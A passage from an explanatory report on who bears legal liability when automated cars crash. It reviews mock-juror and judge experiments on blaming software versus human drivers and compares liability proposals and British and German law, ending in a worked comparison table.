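The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of having a machine involved. Vasquez was filmed, McGee was pressing the accelerator, and the Nissan's driver was never caught. Any of those facts might have affected the outcome more than whether software or a person was driving.

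There are also too few deaths to show whether prosecutors are lenient towards companies. Suppose prosecutors charge 2 per cent of sober drivers who kill someone and stay at the scene, which is roughly the Long Island rate. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only after about 150 comparable deaths without a charge against a company. If they charge a quarter of such drivers who are at fault, as in the Washington region, 11 deaths would be enough. Among the crashes here, an automated driving system, as opposed to driver assistance, clearly contributed to only one death, the one in Tempe.

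## Experiments on whether people blame machines more

To isolate the effect of software on blame, researchers write a short account of an invented crash and vary only who or what was driving. Each reader gets one version at random, then rates the driver's blame, often on a scale from 0 to 100, divides the fault between the parties, or sets a sum in damages. Because the versions are assigned randomly, researchers can attribute a large enough difference between the groups' average answers to the change of driver.

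*Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (Cho et al., 2026), a Korean trial that ran from December 2025 to March 2026, used an elaborate form of this design. Its 6,200 participants acted as mock judges of night-time collisions, each judging six cases with an animated video of each crash. They split the fault on a slider and chose an award for pain and suffering on top of a fixed economic loss of 30 million won (about $22,500). The registration describes the design but not the findings, so most of the evidence still comes from older experiments.

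### When the machine drives alone

Most participants in these experiments are ordinary people recruited online, but Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 967 American and Canadian judges in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). In their first experiment, 531 judges read about a taxi that hit a jaywalking woman who was glancing at her phone. Glare from a mirrored building had interfered with either a human driver's vision or a self-driving car's sensors, depending on the version. The same company owned both kinds of taxi, and the judges read that the two had similar accident rates.

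On average, the judges put 52 per cent of the fault on the self-driving taxi and 43 per cent on the human-driven one. They all came from states where a pedestrian who bears more than half the fault collects nothing, so the difference often decided whether she would get any money. Of the judges who read about the self-driving taxi, 67 per cent would have let her collect something, compared with 51 per cent of those who read about the human-driven one.

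That gap may not reflect prejudice. Rachlinski and Wistrich acknowledge that the judges may have thought poor testing by engineers was worse than a driver's momentary lapse. A judge might also think that a company should have foreseen glare.

The result of their second experiment is harder to defend. The taxi had hit a woman in a crosswalk, the company had accepted full liability, and the parties had already settled her medical bills and lost wages. The 436 judges only had to value her pain and suffering, which the materials described in the same words whether the taxi was self-driving or human-driven. Those who gave a figure awarded an average of $330,000 in the self-driving version, 29 per cent more than the $256,000 in the human-driven one.

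The median award was $100,000 in both groups, so the typical judge was probably unaffected. The gap came from the extremes. Nine judges awarded nothing in the self-driving version, compared with 21 in the human one, and 23 awarded $1 million or more in the self-driving version, compared with 15 in the human one. Republican judges' average award rose from $172,000 to $365,000 when software was driving, but Democratic judges' average hardly changed. The Republican figures come from fewer than 90 judges, so a few large awards could have affected them substantially.

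Both versions had a company as the defendant, so the company's wealth cannot explain the results. In practice, a robotaxi company's crashes will usually be compared with those of private motorists, and mock jurors in an older experiment awarded more against companies than against individuals who had done the same thing. The difference in real awards could therefore be larger than the difference found with the judges.

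Most experiments with the general public also find that people judge machines more harshly. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe one by Liu, Du and Xu in which people felt worse about a crash, and rated it as more serious, when the car was self-driving than when a person was driving, even when the victim died in both versions. In another experiment, participants blamed the software more than a human driver in five of six crash scenarios. The exception was a crash that the driver had a chance to anticipate, perhaps because participants thought a person would be better at anticipating it.

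*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) tested whether people make allowances for what is hard for a human driver and what is hard for software. A drunk man who jumps into the road mainly challenges a person's reactions. When a car can pass a stationary vehicle only by illegally crossing the centre line, the situation may be harder for software, which has to work out that breaking the rule is sensible. One would expect people to forgive the human more in the first situation and the software more in the second.

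In experiments with 198 and 317 people, participants blamed driving software more than human drivers overall, and in the larger experiment they did so in both complex and unfamiliar situations. They blamed both kinds of driver less when the task was difficult. Average blame in the larger experiment was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. The reported statistics imply that whether the driver was software or a person explained only 2 or 3 per cent of the variation in blame, while the type of situation explained more than a quarter.

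People may blame software more than human drivers because they expect it to drive better and are harsher when it disappoints them. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023) argues that people's beliefs about what the cars can do determine how they blame them. But the participants in Franklin and colleagues' larger experiment thought the software slightly more likely than a person to make a mistake, and still blamed it more. They may hold machines to a higher standard, whether or not they expect machines to meet it.

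### When a person shares the driving

People blame software less when someone was supposed to be supervising it. Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, ran five experiments about cars with two drivers, one to drive and one to step in if the first made an error. In the main version, the first driver heads for a pedestrian, the second does nothing, and the pedestrian dies. When one driver was human and the other was software, participants blamed the human more, whichever role the human had, even though both had failed.

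| Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
| 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
| 389 | Short description, with a choice between killing one pedestrian or five | 3.6 |
| 375 | Realistic news article | 10.7 |
| 2,000, nationally representative | Realistic news article | 2.6 |

The last row best represents the American public, and its gap is small. The experiment with 375 people used the same kind of article and found a gap four times as large, so the size of the effect seems to depend largely on who takes part. Still, 33 of the 40 demographic groups in the national sample blamed the human more.

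Participants also blamed the machine less when a human was present. When software drove alone and killed the pedestrian, participants gave it 75.6 points of blame. That fell to 59.5 when a person was monitoring it, and to 48.5 when the person was driving and the software was the backup. If only the person or only the machine made an error, participants mostly blamed the one that erred.

These results seem to conflict with those of Peng Liu's research group. The Society for Risk Analysis's *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* reports on experiments by Liu and Du in which people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the driver, although the driver could take control. Rachlinski and Wistrich add that participants wanted more compensation for the victim when the automation caused the crash.

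Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each team asked people to compare. Liu and Du compared a crash that the automation caused with one that the human caused, while Awad and Levine found their effect in crashes where both had failed. Participants who have to divide the blame within one car can see that the person ignored a duty to watch. The judges in the taxi experiment had no such person to blame and compared the car with a pedestrian. Compensation is a separate question, because people can award a victim more without deciding that one driver was worse than another.

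In *Human and machine drivers*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023) found a result between the two. When a person and a machine jointly caused a crash, participants wanted the driver and the manufacturer to share responsibility. They also held the driver less responsible as the level of automation rose, partly because they thought the driver had less control. Some disagreement remains, since Awad and Levine found no reliable difference between humans and machines when only one had erred, while Liu and Du found one.

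Blaming the supervisor can be unfair. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people blame drivers even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. A supervisor whose attention has drifted may need more time to refocus than an emergency allows. Elish called this kind of misplaced blame a "moral crumple zone", and a jury drawn from the same public could well blame a supervising driver in the same way.

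A person who only rides in a driverless car gets much less blame. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people rated how much five parties were to blame for a crash with a pedestrian. When the car was fully autonomous, they put little blame on its user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government. However, Zhai found in *Not in Control, but Liable?* that people hold the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than ordinary taxi passengers. People expect these occupants to have foreseen the risk of using such a car, but don't think they have more control than taxi passengers do.

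### Blame for another driver's mistake

A careful company might accept greater liability for its own errors if it could avoid them by improving its software, but it can do less to avoid blame for other people's errors. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, a 2023 paper by De Freitas and colleagues, studied crashes in which the automated car was not at fault. Participants still held the car's maker more liable than they held a human driver in the same position or the maker of that driver's car.

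The proposed explanation is that people blame the automated car more because they imagine a human driver avoiding the crash. Suppose a van runs a red light and hits a car that had the green. If a person was driving the car, people have little reason to imagine a different outcome. But if software was driving, they notice that the occupant had no control, and they imagine the occupant driving and swerving in time. This makes the automated car seem defective, even though a real driver might well have been hit too.

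Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a similar result from a driving simulator experiment in which another car clearly caused the crash. People who drove themselves blamed the other car, but those using the automated system blamed the system.

This matters more as the software improves, because other people's mistakes then make up a larger share of the crashes that remain. Waymo says human drivers already cause nearly all the injury crashes involving its cars. An early example of the legal risk is a 2017 case in which a motorcyclist collided with a General Motors self-driving car in San Francisco. The police blamed only the motorcyclist in their report, but he sued and the company settled. Marchant and Bazzi, who describe the case, doubt that a lawyer would have taken it against a human driver.

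### What juries are likely to do

Marchant and Bazzi predict that juries will be harsh on driverless cars, and that punitive damages will be larger and more frequent than in earlier cases against carmakers. Their reasoning draws on several habits of jurors:

- **Fear of the unfamiliar.** People overestimate risks that are new, uncertain and outside their control.
- **Hindsight.** Once a crash has happened, it looks more preventable than it did beforehand. An expert for the victim can often point to a few lines of code that would have avoided it, though the engineers had to choose among countless possible improvements.
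- **Betrayal.** People react especially badly when a product that promised safety injures someone. In one study they would accept double the risk of death to avoid a small chance that a safety device itself would kill them.
- **Dislike of cost-benefit analysis.** Mock jurors imposed punitive damages more often, and in larger amounts, on a company that had weighed the cost of a safety improvement than on one that had not.

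Mock jurors in the experiments on cost-benefit analysis awarded higher damages when the company had placed a higher value on human life in its calculations. Every maker of driving software has to decide when further testing is no longer worth the delay, and a memo recording that decision could be the most damaging document at a trial.

A good safety record may help a company less than it hopes. In cases about defective designs, courts usually compare a product with similar products. Honda could not defend its all-terrain vehicles by comparing them with snowmobiles and motorcycles. A jury may therefore hear that a rival's robotaxi would have stopped, but not that a human driver would have been more dangerous. Marchant and Bazzi think the comparison with human drivers is more likely to count when jurors decide on punitive damages.

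Jurors also tend to look at the number of accidents and ignore how much activity produced them. In one experiment, people thought a chemical company with two accidents in 10,000 trips was as reckless as one with two in 50,000. Marchant and Bazzi expect this tendency to favour makers of driverless cars, since safer cars should have few accidents. But it could hurt a company with a large fleet. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's 271 million miles imply about 180 injury crashes, a total that a lawyer can make sound very bad to jurors.

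People also expect self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. Marchant and Bazzi cite a Chinese study by Liu and others in which people would "tolerate" the cars if they were four to five times safer, but would "broadly accept" them only if they were about a hundred times safer. Waymo's injury crash rate is less than a fifth of its human benchmark, so it would just pass the lower test. Even a car with perfect software could hardly pass the higher one as long as human drivers kept crashing into it. Marchant and Bazzi also cite the law professor Mark Geistfeld, who thinks courts would regard a car as reasonably safe if it were twice as safe as a human driver.

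The prediction that juries will be harsh rests on general psychology and on verdicts against carmakers and chemical companies. In the experiment with judges, average damages rose by 29 per cent, which supports the direction of the prediction but is far from the runaway awards that Marchant and Bazzi fear. Awad and Levine, by contrast, expect juries to excuse the manufacturers of cars with shared control, which would give those companies too little reason to improve their designs. Both forecasts could be right, the first for robotaxis and the second for driver assistance. The Miami verdict in the Tesla case gives some support to each, because the jury put most of the fault on the driver but also imposed punitive damages on the company.

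Automation can also protect the person who uses it from blame. In a 2021 mock-jury study by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, which Rachlinski and Wistrich cite, jurors were less likely to find a doctor liable if the doctor's decision agreed with an algorithm's. Jurors may see the algorithm as a second opinion that shows the doctor acted reasonably. But agreeing with the machine is no defence for a supervising driver, whose job is to catch its mistakes.

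### From likely verdicts to fair rules

Lawyers and insurers can use these findings when they negotiate. If judges behaved as they did in the taxi experiment, a jaywalker would be about a third more likely to collect some compensation in a case involving a self-driving taxi than in one involving a human-driven taxi, and settlement offers ought to reflect that. The exact figures deserve little weight because participants read only about a page, alone, without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. Many had also never seen a driverless car. Awad and Levine collected the data for their first two experiments in 2017, before any robotaxi company had opened to the public.

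Better experiments would still not settle what liability ought to be. In Minnesota and Texas, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave the human taxi driver one of three names. The judges put 39 per cent of the fault on Brad, 43 per cent on DeShawn and 47 per cent on Bonnie, compared with 52 per cent on the software. Sixty per cent of the judges put at least half the fault on Bonnie, while only 43 per cent did so for Brad. This difference does not justify making women pay more for the same crash, and a tendency to blame software more does not by itself justify making it more liable.

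Some of the extra blame for software may be justified, because software can sometimes stop in time when a person could not. The Korean trial can test whether people reason this way, because only some of its driverless cars have an infrared camera that could have prevented the crash. If participants are harsher only on the cars with the camera, they are responding to what the car could have done. If they are equally harsh on both, they are probably responding to the fact that it is a machine. Awarding extra money for identical pain when the company has already accepted liability looks much more like a mistake that courts should correct.

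There is still a serious argument for giving public attitudes some weight. Driverless cars save lives only if people ride in them and allow them on their streets, and people who distrust the cars may do neither. In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, Kim, Cho and colleagues studied how people choose between hypothetical self-driving cars and found that people favour measurable safety and institutions that are accountable for accidents. A stricter rule could therefore speed up adoption by reassuring the public, even though it raises the makers' costs.

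This is a good reason to make companies pay promptly and in full and report crashes honestly, but a weaker reason to make them pay more than the cost of the harm they cause. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a study in which a car's behaviour after a collision strongly affected how people judged the crash, and participants thought an automated car should stop, record what had happened and call the police. Kim and colleagues' participants wanted an institution to be accountable, but that doesn't mean they wanted it to pay extra.

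Public fear can also fade while the law it prompted remains in force. In surveys that Rachlinski and Wistrich report, the share of American drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car fell from 78 to 63 per cent in a single year. A penalty designed to calm the public in one decade could be an unnecessary burden in the next, although a legislature could set an expiry date.

The argument from trust would also justify leniency wherever the public is too forgiving. If people excuse driver assistance because they blame the driver, a rule that followed their attitudes would treat the system's makers leniently, however badly they had designed it. Anyone who rejects that conclusion accepts that liability should depend on what the maker did and what harm followed, with public opinion secondary at most.

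## Proposals for making vehicle manufacturers liable

Most proposals for driverless cars differ on whether the victim should have to show that the car drove badly, and on whether courts should compare its driving with a careful person's or with that of better software. All the American proposals would change ordinary product liability, which was designed for a different kind of crash.

In *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, Marchant and Lindor (2012) consider design defects the most important kind of defect for driverless cars. Manufacturing defects and missing warnings will rarely explain a robotaxi crash, because every copy of the software is the same and warnings in the manual don't reach pedestrians. Some courts judge a design by how safe a reasonable consumer would expect the product to be, but that test is losing favour, especially in technical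 cases. The victim therefore usually has to show that a safer design was reasonably available.

In a federal study of 5,471 crashes that Marchant and Lindor cite, the driver was the main cause of 5,096 and the vehicle of 130, or about 2 per cent. Few victims had to bring a design claim, so lawyers could treat each one as a special project. When a car has no driver, the victim of almost any crash it causes has to bring a design claim, and may have to hire an engineer to show that a better design was feasible and an economist to show that it was worth the cost.

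Some scholars think the courts will be able to handle claims over automated vehicles. Walker Smith (2017) thinks existing product liability law is probably compatible with automated driving. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, points out that faulty software has killed people before and that courts could establish fault without finding the faulty line of code. This is more reassuring for a family with a large claim over a death than for someone with a smaller claim, such as one for a broken wrist.

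### Judging software as a driver

*Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes that state legislatures create a "computer driver" claim against vehicle manufacturers. Victims would have to show that the car drove less carefully than an attentive, sober person would have, but they would not have to show why. This would spare most of them the expense of proving a design defect. Manufacturers would keep the defences that motorists have, including comparative negligence.

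In *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023), Koopman stresses that the standard is a "reasonable driver", not an "average driver", so a company could not excuse running a red light by pointing to its record. Koopman would keep product liability in its usual role, so a victim could still sue over a badly designed sensor.

The proposal to treat driving software as a driver is also constitutionally convenient because it leaves power over driving with the states. If the software counts only as equipment, which the federal government regulates, that power shifts to the federal government as the software spreads.

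Cars that a person sometimes drives need further rules. Widen and Koopman distinguish four modes of operation (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and specify who has the main responsibility for avoiding harm as a car moves between them. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2023) proposes a period after the software hands over control during which the person cannot be contributorily negligent as a matter of law. Suppose a legislature set that period at ten seconds. A car travelling at 60 miles an hour signals its owner to take over when a stalled truck is 400 feet ahead, and hits the truck four and a half seconds later. Because the crash happened within the ten seconds, the manufacturer could not blame the owner for reacting too slowly.

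While a person is supervising, the car must effectively monitor whether he is paying attention, and he must step in when he could reasonably be expected to know that he should. These rules are meant to keep the supervisor from becoming a "moral crumple zone". They would have helped in the Key Largo case, where the jury had to divide the blame between Tesla and a driver who was reaching for his phone, without a statute defining the duties of either while Autopilot was on.

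The computer driver proposal would give manufacturers the same liability that the law formally imposes on human drivers. In practice, victims would recover more than they do from human drivers, because manufacturers can generally pay in full. The proposal's main gap is crashes that good software could have avoided but a human driver could not. Victims of those crashes would have to bring product liability claims, which require expert witnesses.

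### A lighter rule for safer software

Abbott (2018) proposes almost the same test because of the opposite concern, that the law discourages automation. *The Reasonable Computer* argues that it does so because a company whose human driver causes a crash is liable only for negligence, while the maker of driving software is strictly liable for the same crash. Abbott would judge the software's driving by negligence once the maker had proved, on the balance of probabilities, that the software was safer on average than a person. The manufacturer and others in the supply chain would still pay.

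He would accept a weaker incentive to improve the software because, once it is much safer than people, getting more of it on the road saves more lives than improving it further. In an example with two cars, a human driver kills one person per 100 million miles and the software kills one per billion. If each drives 10 billion miles, 110 people die. Making the software ten times safer reduces the total to 101, while replacing the human driver with a second copy of the existing software reduces it to 20.

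Victims could challenge the maker's proof with later evidence. If Tesla predicted one death per 200 million miles but its cars killed someone every 50 million, victims could use the actual rate to bring strict liability back. If a car was safer overall but worse in rain, the negligence test would still apply to a crash in the rain, although the maker would probably lose such a case anyway. The test would cover only work that a person could have done, so it would apply to a robotaxi's driving software but not to its engine.

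Strict liability may not be the heavier burden on manufacturers that Abbott assumes. Marchant and Lindor observe that courts have brought questions of reasonableness into strict liability, and in design cases it has nearly converged with negligence. A victim who only has to show that the car ran a red light has an easier case than one who must prove that a safer design existed. Abbott's negligence rule, though intended to relieve manufacturers, might therefore lead to more successful claims against them for ordinary driving errors.

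Koopman and Widen's computer driver proposal would add a negligence claim and keep product liability, while Abbott would replace product liability with negligence. The proposals therefore differ when the software does something a careful person might also have done. If the car reacted faster than any person but slower than a rival's software, a victim would have no claim about the driving under Abbott's rule. *Liability for Robots*, an economic analysis, would also move robot accidents from product liability to fault-based rules, because robots replace human decisions. It also finds that encouraging people to switch to robots would probably reduce accident costs dramatically, even if the law could not make the robots safer.

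Abbott's rule also matches the law on the books, but only for manufacturers that have passed the safety test. The rule does not take the enforcement record into account. That record would strengthen his complaint, because weak enforcement makes human driving even cheaper.

### When people are judged by the computer

Abbott also proposes a later stage at which people would have to drive as well as software does. For example, a driver going 40 miles an hour hits a child who runs into the road 150 feet ahead. The driver would be liable if a self-driving version of the same car would have stopped in about 100 feet, even if no human could have done better. This standard would make most people close to strictly liable for the crashes they cause.

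The victim would first have to show that the driver could practicably have used a self-driving car. The new standard would not apply if such cars were unavailable or cost, say, $1 million. Abbott considered a simpler rule, that a reasonable person would not have been driving at all, but rejected it because people may still drive more safely than software in some conditions. If software is ten times safer in general but half as safe on ice, a person who skids on black ice should not be liable merely for driving. Courts would eventually judge software in the same way, and could compare an Audi's stopping distance with a Volvo's.

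This follows a long legal tradition. Since the nineteenth century, courts have refused to excuse people for being slower or clumsier than average, because the injured neighbour suffers just as much. Under the stricter standard of care in Abbott's later stage, victims would win more judgments against motorists, but motorists would have no more money to pay them unless legislators also raised the insurance minimum.

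### A whole fleet as one driver

The law professor Mark Geistfeld proposed in 2017 that courts should judge an automated vehicle's design by the performance of the whole fleet rather than by a single crash. He reasoned that because the same software drives every car, the fleet resembles a single, highly experienced driver, and its overall performance is the best evidence of whether the design is reasonably safe. According to the summary in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility* (Abraham and Rabin, 2019), a maker would escape liability for design defects if testing before sale showed that the vehicle was at least twice as safe as conventional ones and the maker had warned consumers of the remaining risk. Geistfeld suggested expressing that risk as the cost of insuring the car.

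A victim would have to challenge the testing or the warning, or show that the system had malfunctioned. Geistfeld intended the comparison with conventional cars to apply during a transitional period, until driverless cars became the norm. His proposal uses how often human drivers crash as a safety baseline but ignores the record of enforcement against those drivers.

Abraham and Rabin think the test is too easy to pass. They argue that product law has never excused a design for being better than an obsolete one, and that a chainsaw's trigger guard can be defective even if the saw is twice as safe as one with no guard. Waymo's cars have had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than their human benchmark, so Waymo would pass. It would then have a defence to a design claim if one of its cars hit a child while passing a stopped school bus. Casey calls a blanket safe harbour of this kind "fatally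 flawed".

A good average safety record can also hide dangerous driving software. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet with 10 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, where the entire gain comes from automatic emergency braking that many older cars lack. These cars are more dangerous with the driving software on than with a person at the wheel, but the comparison with older cars conceals this. In another of their examples, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 per cent and every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. Both fleets could pass a test based on averages. Abbott's rule has the same weakness in how it decides which cars qualify, though a court applying it would still hold the maker liable for the deaths at stop signs, while a court applying Geistfeld's rule might not.

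A warning also does little for people outside the car. A buyer who learns of the risk can pay less or choose another model, but a pedestrian never agreed to the risk and gets no discount for bearing it.

### Payment without fault

In 2014 the law professor David Vladeck instead proposed strict liability without proof of a defect. He limited it to failures that nobody could reasonably trace to a design, manufacturing or programming error, although Abraham and Rabin describe his scheme as covering all injuries from highly automated cars.

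That category may be small, because courts can already infer a defect from a pattern of similar failures. Engineers never found a definite cause for the sudden acceleration that many Toyota owners reported, yet an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million in one such case in 2013, and the company moved to settle hundreds of others. Vladeck was concerned with the single, unexplained failure, such as a car that was programmed to steer into a wall to avoid a pedestrian but instead brakes gently and hits her. He thought it unfair for a blameless victim to bear the loss when the companies could spread it through their prices. A predictable rule would also save everyone the cost of a long dispute between experts.

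Vladeck would make the car's maker and its component suppliers jointly liable, so the victim could collect full damages from any of them. Abraham and Rabin see no need for this, since a carmaker can agree with its suppliers in advance on who will bear which losses. Vladeck's liability rule is stricter than the one for human drivers, because a motorist who drove carefully owes nothing for an accident that nobody can explain. He also raised the possibility of making the car itself a legal person that carries its own insurance.

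Abraham and Rabin propose "manufacturer enterprise responsibility", which would replace lawsuits almost entirely with a federal fund. The fund would pay for every bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of a highly automated vehicle, whether or not the vehicle had a defect. Manufacturers would finance it, at first according to market share and later according to how often and how badly their own cars hurt people. The injured person would claim through the car owner's insurer, much as an injured employee claims workers' compensation.

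The victim would only have to show that the car's operation caused the injury. A pedestrian who stepped directly in front of the car would get nothing, but Abraham and Rabin expect such exclusions to be rare. Ordinary carelessness would not reduce the payment. The fund would have to prove any claim that the car's owner was at fault, for example for neglecting a software update.

| Loss | What the fund would pay |
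|---|---|
| Medical costs | All, less small charges to the patient |
| Lost wages | Up to $1 million |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $500,000, for listed permanent or long-term injuries |
| Death | Up to $1 million to the heirs |
| Property damage | Nothing |

In exchange, victims would lose the right to sue over defects. They could still seek punitive damages where state law allowed it, or sue an outsider such as a hacker. Most victims would gain, since they would be paid sooner and without proving anything, but some of the worst injured would lose. A person who earned $80,000 a year and could not work for 25 years would lose $2 million in wages and collect half of it. Buyers could pay for higher limits covering anyone their car hurt, but a pedestrian would benefit only if the buyer of the car that hit them had done so.

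The scheme could also charge makers for other people's mistakes, depending on how it treated crashes with ordinary cars. Abraham and Rabin discuss letting the people in those cars claim from the fund even if their own driver was at fault, perhaps with an exception for the most reckless drivers. Waymo's injury crash rate implies about 17 injury crashes over the 25.3 million miles in the Swiss Re study, while the company expected to pay for injuries in two. Paying for all 17 would multiply its claims by more than eight, but human drivers would have had about 25 injury claims over the same distance. A fleet as safe as Waymo's could apparently pay for all injuries in the crashes it was involved in and still have fewer to pay for than motorists do, though a fleet only slightly safer than human drivers could not.

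Abraham and Rabin want manufacturers to pay for even unavoidable accidents, so that manufacturers keep looking for ways to prevent them. They doubt that the cost would keep driverless cars off the market, given the profits at stake. This is plausible for the largest companies but less so for a newcomer.

The scheme's biggest practical problem is its start date. It would begin when a quarter of all vehicles registered in the United States were highly automated. That is more than 70 million vehicles, whereas Waymo's June recall covered nearly 4,000. Until that threshold is reached, victims would depend on the product law that Abraham and Rabin consider unsuitable. They did not mean the figure to be exact, and a threshold based on miles driven would be met sooner, since a robotaxi drives far more than a private car. Covington's *Insurance for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a similar idea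 from the law professor Tracy Hresko Pearl, who would have NHTSA pay claims from a fund modelled on the federal programme for people injured by vaccines.

### Making carmakers pay for human drivers too

Nearly all these proposals base their comparison with human drivers on the law as written. A Cato Institute article starts instead from how that law works in practice. It argues that negligence law could in theory give motorists the right reasons to be careful, but that it requires courts and drivers to weigh costs and benefits they are not equipped to judge. Medical and disability insurers or taxpayers end up bearing much of the cost of crashes. The article proposes making carmakers liable for accidents involving any car they sell, including those that people drive.

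This would remove the advantage human driving gets from weak enforcement. In the earlier example, where human driving causes 10 cents of harm a mile and software causes 5, the software would regain its full 5-cent advantage without a subsidy. Shavell, by contrast, proposes payments to the state on the assumption that every car already drives itself.

The obvious objection is that a carmaker cannot keep a drunk customer from driving, and careful owners would pay for his crashes through the price of their cars. Carmakers could reduce this unfairness by charging according to how each person drove, but they would have to monitor every driver closely. They would also have a reason to fit devices that limit speed or detect alcohol. The proposal treats people and software equally by making the consequences of harm greater for both than those human drivers now face in practice. Of all the American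 schemes, it best fits the evidence on unpaid injuries, but it is probably the hardest to enact because it would affect every car purchase in the country.

### Britain: the insurer pays first

Britain has already enacted a rule under which victims need not prove a defect. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people injured. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. Any dispute about the software therefore falls to the insurer, which has its own engineers and lawyers.

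The victim has to show that the car was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident. Her own carelessness reduces the payment, as it would in a claim against a motorist. An insurer can refuse to pay an owner who made forbidden changes to the software or skipped a critical update, but it cannot refuse a pedestrian's claim on those grounds. This part of the Act took effect in April 2021 and applies only to vehicles the government has formally recognised as able to drive themselves.

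The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers authorisation and punishment. Ministers must write safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British criminal law defines careless driving in nearly the same words, so Parliament based its standard on the law as written, not on how strictly it is enforced against motorists. The standard governs whether a type of vehicle may use the roads, but it doesn't decide individual claims, which the insurer must pay even if the car drove faultlessly.

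Under the British Act, a company must answer to the regulator for how each of its authorised vehicles drives. The regulator can order it to correct a fault, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. He must still keep it insured and roadworthy, and he becomes responsible again if the car asks him to take over and he does not do so in the time allowed. Koopman and Widen's protected handover period is similar, but it concerns compensation rather than crime. The Act would not have given Vasquez immunity, because she was a safety driver in a test car. If she had been a user-in-charge in an authorised car, her failure to watch the road would not have been a driving offence.

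The Act's new criminal offences include giving the regulator false or misleading safety information and withholding information that a company should have supplied. Both the company and the senior person it has named as responsible can commit these offences. The penalties are much heavier if the deception leads to a death or serious injury. The Cruise case shows why these offences make sense, because American prosecutors could not easily have based a criminal charge on the car pulling over with a woman underneath it, but they could prove that the company had filed a false report.

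Most of the 2024 Act still needs detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it intended to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, and to allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

Britain's scheme exceeds the human standard for compensation, because a pedestrian hit by a careful motorist has no claim against him. The difference in what victims collect is smaller than it would be in America, because British motorists must carry unlimited insurance for injuries to other people and an industry fund compensates the victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers.

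### Germany: one rule for every car

German law has held the keeper of a motor vehicle strictly liable since 1909. The keeper, usually the owner, must compensate anyone injured by the vehicle's operation, even if nobody drove badly. The only general defence is force majeure, such as an extraordinary natural event. The driver is also liable unless he can show he was not at fault. An injured pedestrian can claim directly from the keeper's insurer.

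Germany largely kept its existing liability rule when it allowed automated cars. Amendments in 2017 covered cars that drive themselves but can prompt a person to take over, and a law in force since July 2021 allows driverless cars in approved areas. The keeper remains liable in both cases. A driverless car must also have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off or approve a manoeuvre remotely, and the keeper's insurance must cover that person too. Parliament raised the limit on strict liability for deaths and injuries in one accident from €5 million to €10 million when an automated system causes the harm.

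Apart from that higher limit, Germany applies the same liability standard to AI driving as to human driving, and that standard is already strict. The law is also enforced much as written, since every car must carry at least €7.5 million of cover for injuries. The manufacturer pays only if the insurer or the victim brings a product claim, which the new EU product liability directive makes easier for products sold from December 9, 2026. The keeper of a robotaxi is typically the company that runs it, so the distinction between keeper and manufacturer would matter less for a robotaxi run by a company like Waymo than it does for a family car.

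Private owners cannot improve the software, and if insurers seldom pursue manufacturers, owners will pay for bad designs through their premiums and manufacturers will have less incentive to fix them. Britain has the same problem. Abraham and Rabin doubt that premiums would put much pressure on carmakers, because buyers would have to compare insurance quotes for different models and carmakers would have to work out which sales they had lost as a result.

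### The same crash under each rule

A pedestrian crosses a city street mid-block at night, and a driverless car going 30 miles an hour brakes half a second late. The result depends on what "late" means, so the table gives two versions.

In version A, she becomes visible 70 feet ahead. Good software would react in 0.3 seconds and stop 14 feet short of her. This car takes 0.8 seconds and hits her at about 13 miles an hour. An attentive human driver would have taken 1.5 seconds and hit her at about 29.

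In version B, she becomes visible 115 feet ahead. An attentive person would stop 6 feet short. The software takes 2 seconds to react, half a second longer than the person, and hits her at about 18 miles an hour.

In this example, her losses come to $1 million, including $500,000 in medical costs, and fall within the limits of Abraham and Rabin's fund. Any court dividing the fault assigns her 30 per cent. The first row shows a human driver for comparison, who is attentive in version A and half a second slow in version B.

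| Rule | Who pays | What she must show | Version A: slower than good software | Version B: slower than a person | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver, $30,000 policy | His insurer | Careless driving | $0 | $30,000 | The human record |
| US product liability | Manufacturer | A defect, usually with experts | $700,000 if she proves it | $700,000 if she proves it | Ignores |
| Computer driver | Manufacturer | Worse driving than a careful person's | $0, but she can try a product claim | $700,000 | Matches the law on the books |
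| Abbott, first stage | Manufacturer and suppliers | The same, once the maker has proved its software safer than people | $0 | $700,000 | Matches the law on the books |
| Abbott, later stage | Manufacturer and suppliers | Worse driving than good software's | $700,000 | $700,000 | Matches people, who face the same new standard |
| Geistfeld | Manufacturer | Poor testing or warnings, or a malfunction | $0 if the fleet passes and nothing malfunctioned | The same | Ignores |
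| Vladeck | Manufacturer and suppliers | A failure that nobody can explain | Payment if unexplained, otherwise a product claim | The same | Exceeds |
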